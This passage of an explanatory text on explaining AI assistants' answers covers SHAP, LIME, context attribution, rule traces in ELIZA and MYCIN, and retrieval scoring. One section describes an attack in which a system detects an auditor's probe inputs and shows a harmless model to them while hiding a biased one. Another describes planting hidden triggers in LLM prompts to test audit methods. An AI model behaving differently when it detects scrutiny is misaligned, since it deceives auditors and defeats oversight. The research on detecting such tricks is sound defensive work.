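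Rauba and colleagues' method reports an effect size and a p-value for each word. In an example with a medical prompt, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect, so a ranking alone would have mostly reflected noise. The p-values are only a rough guide because the method averages them over several replacement words, and an average of p-values is not generally a valid p-value. Rauba and colleagues also found a correlation of just 0.14 between the word rankings for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so an explanation of one model's answer may be useless after an upgrade.

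### What fills the gap

Deleting "opened" from the invented customer's message leaves "I my headphones 20 days ago. Can I return them?" The model's training data probably contained few sentences like this. The model might fill in a verb or respond with a clarifying question, so the change in its answer would partly reflect the broken grammar.

Replacing "opened" with another word avoids that, but the result depends on the replacement. The assistant would probably allow the return if the word were "bought" and still refuse it if the word were "unwrapped". With "lost", it would refuse for a different reason. The effect of "opened" can therefore be measured only relative to a specified alternative.

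SHAP can average over many replacement words instead of picking one. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between averaging over replacements chosen without regard to the rest of the input and averaging only over replacements that fit it. The two methods give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent, and the words of a sentence aren't.

*LIME-LLM*, a variant of LIME, selects words to hide and uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent text. *LIME-LLM* (2026) reports that this produces more stable and plausible explanations than random deletion or free rewriting by a language model. The added stability is useful, but a plausible explanation may not be faithful to how the model produced its output.

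Fluent replacements can also hide a word's influence. If the customer's message went on to mention a broken seal, a language model filling the gap would probably write "opened" again, or a synonym. The word would then score close to 0 even if the assistant relied on it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites work showing that this version of SHAP can also give large scores to features that the model doesn't use. This can happen when an unused feature carries information about one that the model does use.

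For a single answer, writing the replacement by hand is often better. To find out whether it matters that the headphones are open, the engineer could change the message to "I bought these headphones 20 days ago and haven't opened them." This tests one clear contrast, using a sentence a customer might really write.

### What the model already knows

Removing a passage doesn't remove what the model learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage that correctly states that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library. If the model already knew this, removing the passage barely changes the answer, so the passage gets a low score even though it supports the answer.

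To study this, they controlled what three open models knew by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on cybersecurity documents. With no passages supplied, Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%, so these two models had learned much of the material.

The test set has 1,987 questions, each with three passages from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents not used in fine-tuning. GPT-4o rated candidate passages for relevance. The researchers kept the most relevant ones, shuffled them and had GPT-4o join them into one readable text, keeping track of where each passage came from. They then tested ContextCite, TracLLM, TokenShapley and AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out with less compute.

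Fine-tuning changed which passages the methods ranked highest. The agreement between rankings before and after was 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical and the top ranks count most. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.3. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also fell overall. TokenShapley's scores moved only slightly, probably because they don't depend on the probability of the answer, but its rankings changed too.

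The researchers then checked whether the scores could show where a passage came from by labeling high-scoring passages as new to the model and low-scoring ones as already known. The best result, for TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B, was right 52% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. On both 8B models, the results stayed near chance at every cutoff between high and low scores, so the choice of cutoff does not explain the poor performance.

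This result is less surprising than it looks because the test used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages and the original model could not. The fine-tuned model doesn't need the new passages for these questions either, so removing one should matter about as little as removing a familiar one. All six passages were also chosen for relevance, so the test did not compare known passages with irrelevant ones. Still, known and irrelevant passages can both get low scores because removing them changes nothing, and readers can't tell the two kinds apart from the score alone.

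There is also disagreement about what a score should measure. Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should rank a passage the same whether or not the model already knows its content. That standard goes beyond contributive attribution. If the assistant would refuse the return with or without passage B, a low score for B correctly reflects that. It would be a mistake to conclude from the score that B doesn't support the answer and delete the citation.

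The standard checks on attribution methods don't reveal this problem, because they also work by removing text. Trinh and colleagues instead measure how many questions the original model gets right with only the top-ranked passages, and how many it gets right with everything except those passages. For Qwen3-32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest recovered all of the accuracy gained from the context. Removing them lost only 44% of that gain, so the remaining passages must have contained much of the same information.

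The study used fine-tuning as a stand-in for what models learn in their original training. It had no comparison model fine-tuned on unrelated text, so some of the change in rankings may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the knowledge it added.

Asking the question with no passages partly solves this problem. In the invented shop table, the assistant then refuses only 20% of the time, so stored knowledge does not account for the refusal. If it refused 90% of the time, the engineer would learn very little from low passage scores, and rewriting passage B would be a better test than deleting it.

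### Same scores, different behavior

An attribution method reduces many comparisons to one number per unit, and different models can get the same numbers. Bilodeau and colleagues prove how severe this problem can be for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. Completeness is another name for efficiency. Linearity means that if a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

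Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would improve the chance of a loan. A rule looks at the attribution scores and decides whether the model belongs to the group where more income helps or the group where it hurts. Let sensitivity be the worst-case chance of recognizing a model from the second group, and specificity the worst-case chance of recognizing one from the first. The theorem states that for every such rule

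specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule that ignores the scores and guesses at random achieves equality, so in the worst case the scores add nothing.

The proof idea is simple when income is the only feature, because completeness then makes the score equal to the model's output for this applicant minus its average output over the reference data. Changing the model's output only for very different incomes can shift that average enough to produce any score, without changing how the model behaves near the applicant's income. A model where more income helps can therefore have the same score as a model where it hurts.

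This assumes that the feature can take a range of values near the current one, with some reference data further away, and that the set of possible models is rich enough to contain the constructed examples. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

Attribution methods might work better on real models than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments, both at predicting the direction of a change and at finding features the model was sensitive to. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

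None of the experiments used text, and the theorem does not directly cover a passage that is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values, which might include a word with many possible replacements. But the basic problem can occur with just two passages. Here are the probabilities of "no" for the invented shop assistant and for a second invented one:

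| Passages supplied | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A only | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| B only | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For both assistants, passage A has a Shapley value of 0.05 and passage B has 0.65. Yet deleting A from the full text lowers the probability of a refusal ("no") by 0.2 for the first assistant and by only 0.05 for the second. When A is the only passage, it makes a refusal less likely for the first assistant and more likely for the second. Nobody could work out these differences from the scores. Written rules that use "and" and "or" can have the same problem.

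As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. This can take many runs for continuous features. In one of their examples, testing whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features takes roughly 20,000 runs. Most questions about a passage need far fewer. To learn what happens when passage B is missing, the engineer needs only two versions of the input, each run enough times to average out the noise.

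### Systems built to fool the method

So far the system has been an honest one. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, consider a company that wants to hide how its model works from a regulator who can only query it. The attack relies on the fact that LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial inputs. The company trains a detector to tell these from real ones. Its system uses the biased model on inputs that look real and a harmless model on the rest:

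e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the biased model, ψ is the harmless one and e is the system the regulator sees. LIME and SHAP query e mostly with artificial inputs, so their explanations mostly describe ψ.

In one test, f predicted whether defendants would reoffend from their race alone. After the attack, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set. The attack was somewhat less effective against SHAP, displacing race from first place in 84% of cases when ψ used one irrelevant feature and in 67% when it used two. Slack and colleagues attribute this drop to the requirement that SHAP scores add up, which tends to spread them over several features.

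The attack needs a good detector, especially against LIME, where it worked well only when the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was above 0.8. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defense.

Slack and colleagues tested only tabular data, but their attack doesn't depend on tables. Text with half its sentences missing is probably easy to recognize, and an assistant could send it to a different model or prompt. An engineer at the shop has no reason to do this to their own assistant, so the attack matters mainly to outside auditors, who can make it harder by testing with natural variations that real users might send. A system that wasn't built to deceive can also respond differently to broken text, which makes the scores unintentionally misleading.

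Another kind of manipulation changes the input but not the model. Sinha and colleagues (2021) found that small rewordings could change LIME's explanations of text. But according to *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025), the design of that experiment may have made LIME look less stable than it is. LIME samples its altered inputs at random, so its explanation can change even when the text doesn't. Anyone testing a rewording should first run LIME several times on the original text to see how much the explanation varies.

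### When methods disagree, and when they agree

Attribution methods disagree, since each score depends on many choices. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Often neither explanation is wrong, because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend that anyone who publishes attribution scores also report the choices behind them, such as the reference and how features were removed.

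Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found that it can be a mistake to trust a score more because several methods agree on it. They studied GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. They trained a small classifier to identify the sentiment of film reviews from these features, and used SHAP and two gradient-based methods to score each feature's importance to the classifier.

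They then increased each of 116 features in turn and measured how much this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. When the classifier was a small neural network, the three attribution methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. SHAP's correlation with the size of the measured effects was only 0.28, and it did not help predict whether increasing a feature shifted the preference toward "wonderful" or "awful".

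Part of this gap may come from the experiment's design. The scores describe the classifier, while the interventions test GPT-2 itself, and the two may use different features. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because they wanted to know what mattered to the language model. The study also covers only one small model and one task, so it is weak evidence about how accurate SHAP is on a current assistant's input. It is still good evidence that agreement between methods does not show that they are right.

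A further test used pairs of sentences with a known difference. When the researchers added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they deleted a sentiment word, the figure was 52%. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect.

Text attribution has a more basic problem with absences, because it can only score units that are in the input. If the shop's search had failed to find passage B and the assistant had wrongly allowed the return, the passage's absence would have been the most important fact about the answer, but the passage would have had no score.

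### Whether the scores help anyone decide

Even an accurate score may not help the person who reads it. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested the popular practice of having a language model describe SHAP scores in plain prose to make them easier to understand. Earlier work had found that such descriptions rate highly for clarity and plausibility.

The predictions were weekly forecasts of one household's electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 took the place of human readers and made 2,730 judgments across five experiments. In all of the comparisons below, the judges had the SHAP values, so the comparisons test only what the prose added.

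| Task | Correct without the description | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, repeated with a placebo condition | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changed inputs would move the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate errors after studying five earlier examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize forecasts based on corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

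Only the last difference is statistically significant. The others are small, but the study was not large enough to rule out modest benefits, especially in the fourth task, where the estimate was very uncertain.

The placebo was a description written for a different week's forecast. Judges who saw it were right 45.8% of the time, about the same as those who saw the real description or none. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 with no description, 3.90 with the placebo and 3.95 with the real one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence. That seems a little too strong, since the placebo's effect narrowly missed statistical significance, but confidence was nearly as high with the irrelevant description as with the real one.

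The last task had the most worrying result. The researchers corrupted the data so that cold weeks showed unusually low past consumption and warm weeks unusually high consumption, then recalculated the forecasts and SHAP values and had the language models describe them. The descriptions were faithful to the scores, but they made the results sound sensible, and the judges caught only half as many bad forecasts. The descriptions also made the judges slightly more trusting of good forecasts, raising the share they correctly accepted on normal data from 95.0% to 98.3%.

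People might react differently, but two earlier studies of human users, both cited by Lukassen and colleagues, are not encouraging. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people accept more incorrect AI recommendations without improving their joint performance with the AI. In a study by Jesus and colleagues (2021), people who saw LIME or SHAP explanations made less accurate decisions than people who saw only the raw data.

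These results concern decisions about whether to trust a prediction. Scores may still help an engineer looking for a fault, who can follow up a high score by changing the input and rerunning the model. For other readers, Lukassen and colleagues suggest putting a separate warning before the explanation when an input looks unusual, so that fluent prose is less likely to hide the warning.

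## Assistants that follow written rules

An assistant that follows written rules can explain an answer without attribution scores. As the program runs, it can record which rule it executed and which facts met the rule's conditions. This record is exact because it lists the steps that produced the answer.

### How the program picks a reply

Suppose the invented shop used rules instead of a language model. Two rules and a default reply would cover the headphones question:

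| Rule | Conditions | Reply | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Customer wants a return; audio product; opened | No | High |
| 4 | Customer wants a return; 30 days or less | Yes | Low |
| Default | No other rule matches | "Could you rephrase that?" | Lowest |

The program first turns the message into facts. It identifies the customer's intent (what the customer wants done) from the word "return", uses a product list to classify "headphones" as an audio product, and picks out "opened" and "20 days". Rules 4 and 9 both match, so the program runs rule 9, which has the higher priority. The log lists rule 9, the facts it used, and rule 4 as a match that was not run.

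With this log and the rules, an engineer can work out what would have happened in other cases without running the program. If the headphones were still sealed, rule 9 would not match and rule 4 would allow the return. Mistakes are also easy to find. If a customer writes "I never opened them" and the program only searches for the word "opened", the log will show that the program treated the product as opened. The log should also record the version of the rules, since someone may have edited them by the time a customer complains.

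The 1966 program ELIZA has all of these parts in a simple form. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen, 2024) describes how it matches a message against patterns such as "0 YOU 0 ME", in which each 0 stands for any number of words. "It seems like you hate me" fits this pattern and splits into four parts, and the third is "hate". ELIZA then replaces the 3 in the reply "What makes you think I 3 you?" with "hate".

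Because ELIZA uses the highest-ranked match, changing a rank can change the reply even if every pattern stays the same. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) includes a session in which the user of a restored copy of the program raises the rank of "hi" above that of "my". The message "hi to all my friends" then triggers the rule for "hi", which the user had just rewritten to answer "goodbye".

Some replies also depend on dialogue state, which is whatever the program has stored from earlier in the conversation. ELIZA replies "Please don't apologize" the first time a user says "sorry" and "Apologies aren't necessary" the second time. It also saves messages that contain "my". If a later message matches no pattern, ELIZA replies with a question about the oldest saved message, or with its stock reply if nothing is saved. For example, one user began with "My boyfriend made me come here" and many turns later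 got a question about "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here".

### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

Explanations can also come from long chains of rules. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and let them question its reasoning. It worked backward from a goal, such as identifying an organism, by looking for rules that could settle that goal, treating their conditions as new goals, and asking the doctor for missing facts.

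*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues), a chapter revised from a 1977 paper, includes a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether an infection was acquired in the hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and shows rule 037. Three of the rule's conditions are already established: the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), rod-shaped, and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). Under the rule, if the infection also began outside the hospital, there is strong evidence (certainty 0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria.

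When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN shows the next goal up, which is to identify the organism by using the category in rule 003. HOW works in the other direction, tracing a conclusion back to its basis. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism was facultative, it cites rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the doctor asks how it established that the organism was gram-negative, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

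MYCIN can answer because it keeps a history tree of its goals. Part of the tree for this consultation looks like this:

- Identify the organism: asked question 7; rule 009 failed; rule 003 succeeded
  - Find the gram stain: asked question 11
  - Find the category: rule 037 succeeded
    - Find out whether the infection is hospital-acquired: asked question 15

The program answers WHY by reading upward from the current goal and HOW by reading downward. It prints the rules in English by translating them piece by piece, which is feasible because they use only about 60 basic functions.

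The tree can also be used to explain why something did not happen. When a doctor asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus, the program finds rule 033, the only rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus. It reports that it never tried the rule, because the rule required a round organism and this one was known to be a rod. An attribution method would have no contribution from the rule to score, since the rule was never tried.

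Several rules may support the same conclusion. In one consultation, MYCIN's certainty that an organism was E. coli was 0.47 after rule 021, 0.55 after rule 084 and 0.74 after rule 003. The doctor had also suggested E. coli with a certainty of 0.3. MYCIN's figures are running totals, so 0.74 is not rule 003's own share. One would have to rerun the program without rule 003 to know whether E. coli would still have ranked first.

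### What SHAP and LIME make of a rule

SHAP and LIME can score the words of a message to a rule-based assistant, but the scores contain less information than the rule. Take two invented rules that both start a refund. One requires the word "refund" and an order number, and the other requires either. With 1 for a reply that starts a refund and 0 for any other reply, the outputs are:

| Message contains | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
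|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "Refund" only | 0 | 1 |
| Order number only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a customer's message contains both units. Under the "and" rule, whichever unit is added second changes the output from 0 to 1, while under the "or" rule, whichever is added first does. Each unit is first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so its Shapley value is one half under both rules.

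The leave-one-out scores are 1 and 1 under the "and" rule, because removing either unit stops the refund. Under the "or" rule they are 0 and 0, because the other unit is still enough to trigger the refund. The scores distinguish the two rules, but readers could mistake the zeros for evidence that neither unit mattered.

LIME gives nearly the same result as the Shapley values. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what it does with rules like these. LIME chooses at random how many distinct words to delete, with every number equally likely, and then deletes that many. In a long message, all of the p words that an "and" rule requires survive in about 1/(p + 1) of the altered versions. If LIME also gives those versions about equal weight, each required word scores roughly

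6 × [ 1/(p + 1) − 1/(p + 2) ]

and other words score close to 0. That is 1 when p = 1 and one half when p = 2. LIME's scores are also additive across models, and an "or" rule equals two one-word rules minus the "and" rule. Each word in the "or" rule therefore scores 1 − ½, which is again one half.

A unit can even have a Shapley value of 0 when removing it would change the output. Suppose the shop's assistant transfers a customer to a human agent if the message contains both "refund" and an order number, and also if it contains neither, because the request is then unclear. If the message contains only one of them, the assistant sends an automatic reply. For a message with both, removing either unit changes the outcome. But if a transfer counts as 1 and an automatic reply as 0, the first unit added changes the output from 1 to 0 and the second changes it back, so each unit's average contribution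 over the two possible orders is 0.

A series of papers makes a more general case against using Shapley values for rules. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) describes cases where a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that fixes the output. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) checked all 65,534 yes-or-no functions of four variables that can give both answers, and found this problem in 7,800 of them, or 11.9%. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that, for any number of features, some functions have misleading Shapley values. These results don't show how often the rules that companies write have the problem, but someone who can read the rules doesn't need to rely on Shapley values.

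Numerical limits cause a different problem. Rule 4 allows returns up to day 30, so the reply changes only on day 31. Suppose an assistant has only this rule, and 80% of the comparison customers are within the limit. For any customer within the limit, the output is 1 and the average is 0.8, so SHAP gives the number of days a score of 0.2. This score is the same on day 1 and day 30, so it doesn't show where the limit is, whereas the log entry "20 days, limit 30" does.

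Random deletions also mostly produce the default reply, "Could you rephrase that?" If "20 days" counts as one word, 69% of LIME's altered versions of the headphones message get this reply. Rule 9 still fires in only 17%, and rule 4 gives a yes in the other 15%. The scores therefore mostly reflect the difference between a refusal and a failure to understand the message. "Return" and "opened" get equal scores, although deleting "return" leads to the default reply and deleting "opened" leads to a yes. A customer who asks why the shop refused would want to know which words changed the refusal to a yes when deleted.

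If an engineer varies only the latest message, the scores leave out dialogue state. ELIZA brings up the boyfriend because the latest message matched nothing, so it used a message saved much earlier. Deleting words from the latest message will usually leave it still matching nothing, so every word scores 0. The engineer could treat the earlier messages as units too, but would have to restore the saved state before every run, because ELIZA removes a saved message from its list after using it.

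### Where attribution does help

Many assistants use a trained classifier to recognize the customer's intent before any rules apply. The log might contain "intent: return, probability 0.72", which records the classifier's output exactly but doesn't explain it. Suppose a customer of the invented shop writes "My headphones came back from repair and still crackle", and the assistant sends instructions for returning them. The trace shows that this intent triggered the rule for returns. SHAP or LIME might then show that the words "came back" pushed the classifier toward "return".

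This is close to what these methods were designed for, since the classifier outputs one number and takes little compute to run. The engineer should score words by their effect on the classifier's probability rather than on the assistant's reply. If the assistant acts only on probabilities above 0.7, its reply changes when a word moves the probability from 0.69 to 0.72 but not when a word moves it from 0.75 to 0.99. Deleting words still has its usual problems, so it is best to check a word's high score by rewriting the message.

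Attribution is also useful when the rules exist but an outside investigator can't see them. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) tested this on simple rules that Lopardo and Garreau wrote themselves. One rule rated a restaurant review as positive if it contained "good", or both "not" and "bad". LIME gave "good" the highest score, "not" and "bad" equal lower scores, and the other words almost nothing. Mardaoui and Garreau's formula predicts scores of about 0.7 for "good" and 0.2 each for "not" and "bad".

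They compared LIME with Anchors, which presents its explanation as a rule. Anchors searches for the smallest set of words that keeps the prediction the same at least 95% of the time when each of the other words has a 50% chance of being masked. For the rule above, it returned only "good", which is correct in that the word is sufficient by itself, but omits two other words that the rule uses.

Anchors can also drop a word that the prediction requires. For another rule, which required both "very" and "good", Anchors listed both words when "very" appeared four times in a review, but only "good" when "very" appeared five times. This happens because Anchors masks each copy separately. At least one of four copies remains 94% of the time, just under the 95% standard, while at least one of five remains 97% of the time. An explanation written as a rule may therefore not match the rule in the program.

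An investigator without access to the code could use LIME to find the words that matter and then try every combination of them. For the restaurant rule, this takes eight short reviews, which show exactly how the rule treats those three words.

### Rules planted in language models

Researchers have also looked for rules in the behavior of language models, even though nobody may have written any. It is hard to know whether a rule found this way is correct, so Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, planted rules and tested which methods could find them. Sovrano asked each of five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, to explain thousands of topics related to climate, health and gender equality.

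Each model first rated its topics from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, such as how common or how positive they were. A program then added an instruction to the prompt whenever a topic's ratings met a condition. For example, topics rated 4 or lower for commonness got an instruction to answer in one sentence. Other conditions combined two ratings, or applied only to ratings of 1, 3 and 5. Each pairing of a condition with a measure of the answers it should affect, such as length or readability, counted as one trigger, and there were 14 triggers to find.

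Ordinary SHAP scores can rank the qualities by importance, but they don't contain rules. RuleFit builds many decision trees, turns their branches into candidate rules, and keeps the ones that best predict the output. Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, uses SHAP scores to steer RuleFit toward the important qualities when it builds the trees and when it selects the rules. The table gives the share of triggers for which the top-ranked rule was an exact match, averaged over the models. For SHAP, the table gives a similar score for ranking a relevant quality first, which is easier.

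| Type of trigger | SHAP | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Conditions joined by "and" | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Includes separated ranges, such as 1, 3 and 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

Simple decision trees found no exact matches. Across all the triggers, RuleSHAP's top rule was exactly right 57% of the time and RuleFit's 31%. The two methods were nearly equal when a rule only had to pick out the right topics, whatever its exact wording, with a median score for the top rule of 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit, where 1 is perfect. RuleSHAP produced between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, far too many for an auditor to read, so the ranking matters a lot.

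Some of the misses may have come from the model rather than the methods. In Llama-3.1-8B, the planted rule about common topics was only weakly related to answer length (0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1), perhaps because the model often did not follow the instruction.

The experiment tests explanations of a model's overall behavior, not of single answers. A rule such as "uncommon, positive topics get longer explanations" can be true on average without being the reason one explanation is long. For single answers in this experiment, a much better source was the log of the program that added the instructions. The program followed written rules, and its log would show whether a given prompt contained an added instruction.

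Even a rule that predicts every reply may not describe how the model produces it. Friedman and colleagues trained small language models on artificial ELIZA conversations until they imitated the program with high accuracy. ELIZA works through its list of replies to "sorry" in order. The evidence suggests that the trained models used their own earlier replies to determine which one came next. ELIZA's rules would predict most of the models' replies correctly, but a trace of ELIZA's steps would not correctly describe how the models produced them.

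### Why the rule exists

A trace shows which rule the program used, but not whether the rule is a good one. William Clancey discovered how much a trace leaves out when he tried to teach medical students MYCIN's rules through a tutoring program called GUIDON. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolors the teeth. MYCIN did not contain this explanation, so it could only repeat the rule.

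The missing reason matters when the rule shouldn't apply. A doctor who knows that the rule protects children's teeth may still prescribe tetracycline to a child whose infection could be fatal. Adding the reason is hard because doctors often couldn't explain rules they believed and followed. An explanation also has to stop somewhere, and the one for tetracycline soon leads into chemical bonding.

Clancey also objected that a trace doesn't explain the order of events. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It therefore considered alcoholism (rule 535) before steroids (rule 543) for no medical reason. But the order of conditions within a rule was often deliberate. MYCIN established that a patient had meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial, because its developers wanted to go from general to specific. The trace doesn't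 distinguish this plan from the accidental order of the rules.

Some conditions in MYCIN's rules were not medical evidence. The rule about alcoholism required the patient to be over 17 only so that MYCIN wouldn't ask whether a child was an alcoholic. The trace recorded the program's steps exactly, but a student reading it could easily conclude that being an adult was part of the evidence for the diagnosis.

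Clancey's group rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which kept its strategy separate from its medical knowledge. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 "metarules" for carrying them out, none of which mentions medicine. When NEOMYCIN asks whether a patient has been in the hospital recently and the doctor types WHY, it replies that it is asking general questions about medical history to complete the diagnostic information. This explains the order of the questions much better than MYCIN could. But NEOMYCIN still couldn't justify the metarules or explain their order, and Hasling and colleagues left both for future work.

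Clancey describes a small program for justifying individual rules. It connected MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the stages of an infection. Its justification for the rule about alcoholism was that alcoholics may inhale secretions, which lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs.

William Swartout went further with XPLAIN, which he developed to add explanations to a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. He argues in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that a trace can't justify a program's behavior because programmers need the justification only while writing the program and don't put it in the code. XPLAIN therefore built the advice program from medical principles and recorded how it did so.

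The invented shop could more simply write a reason next to each rule. For rule 9, the note might say that the shop can't resell opened audio products as new. An employee who reads this may realize the rule makes little sense for headphones that arrived broken, since the shop couldn't have resold those anyway. But the assistant never uses the note, so if someone changes the rule and forgets to update the note, the replies will change while the stated reason stays the same. XPLAIN's justifications were less likely to go out of date because the program came from the same principles.

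## Assistants that answer from retrieved documents

The search component of a retrieval-augmented assistant is as traceable as a rule-based assistant, because it runs in steps and software can record each step's input and output. The language model that writes the answer leaves no such record of how it used the retrieved passages. Explaining an answer therefore requires finding out both why the search returned those passages and what the model did with them.

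### The steps from question to answer

Software splits the documents into passages before anyone asks a question. A bad split can separate a rule from its exception. For example, the invented shop's 30-day rule ends up in passage A and its ban on returning opened audio products in passage B, and the search finds only A. To spot this, an engineer needs to know which document, version and position each passage came from.

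Many assistants rewrite a question before searching, because "Can I return them?" is a poor search query if the customer mentioned the headphones two messages earlier. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in which a language model turns the question into one or more keyword queries. A retriever then fetches ten documents for each query, and the five with the highest scores go to the model that answers. The rewritten queries may differ from run to run, so reproducing the search requires a log of the exact queries.

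The search then scores passages against the query. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists approximate nearest-neighbor search among the methods for large collections. It is fast because it doesn't compare the query with every passage, so it can miss a good match. If an expected passage is missing from the logged results, the engineer can compute its score directly. If it scores higher than the passages found, the index missed it.

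Most assistants keep only the k highest-scoring passages. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) notes that a larger k makes the relevant passage more likely to be included, but also lets in a larger share of irrelevant ones. Explaining why a passage was left out requires its score, the value of k and the lowest score among the passages kept.

Some assistants add a slower model that reorders or discards the retrieved passages. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) applies SHAP to a model that judges whether a retrieved document is relevant. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation and the Wikipedia article about him, "Henry" added 0.150 to the relevance score and "occupation" added 0.109. When a name in the question was missing from the document, the score fell sharply.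 These results come from nine hand-picked samples, but a model that scores documents this way might also reject passage B, which mentions "audio products" but not "headphones". The log should therefore contain the scores and order before and after this step.

Finally, the assistant either returns a stored text or has a language model write an answer from the passages. The retrieval scores completely explain the choice of a stored text, but for a model-written answer the record to keep is the full prompt. Cheng and colleagues also describe designs that feed retrieved information into the model's internal states or output probabilities, so the prompt would not contain the passages.

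### Splitting a BM25 score

BM25, a keyword-matching formula from the 1990s, is still a common way to score passages. It adds up one number for each query word t:

score = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / [ f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L̄) ]

IDF(t) = ln[ 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) ]

Here f is how often the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and L̄ is the average length. N is the number of passages in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word, so rare words count for more. The setting k₁ controls how much repetition raises the score, and b controls how much length lowers it for long passages.

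Suppose the invented shop has only passages A, B and C, all equally long, and k₁ is 1.2. A word that occurs once then contributes its IDF, and a word that occurs twice contributes 1.375 times its IDF. Passage A contains "return" twice, and passage C contains "days" twice. The customer's question is "I opened my headphones 20 days ago. Can I return them?" Ignoring very common words, and words that none of the passages contain, the scores are:

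| Query word | Passage A | Passage B | Passage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| opened | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| return | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0 |
| days | 0.47 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Total | 1.12 | 1.45 | 0.65 |

This split is exact. Deleting "opened" from the question lowers passage B's score by 0.98 whichever other words are present, so the leave-one-out score and the Shapley value are both 0.98. In the table, "opened" put B ahead of A by 0.98, while "return" and "days" favored A by 0.18 and 0.47, so B ranked above A by 0.33.

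The scores also depend on the rest of the collection. If the shop adds ten more pages about opened products, "opened" becomes a common word and B's lead may disappear, even though the question and passages A and B are unchanged. The engineer therefore cannot recompute the scores unless the log includes the index version.

### Similarity between embeddings

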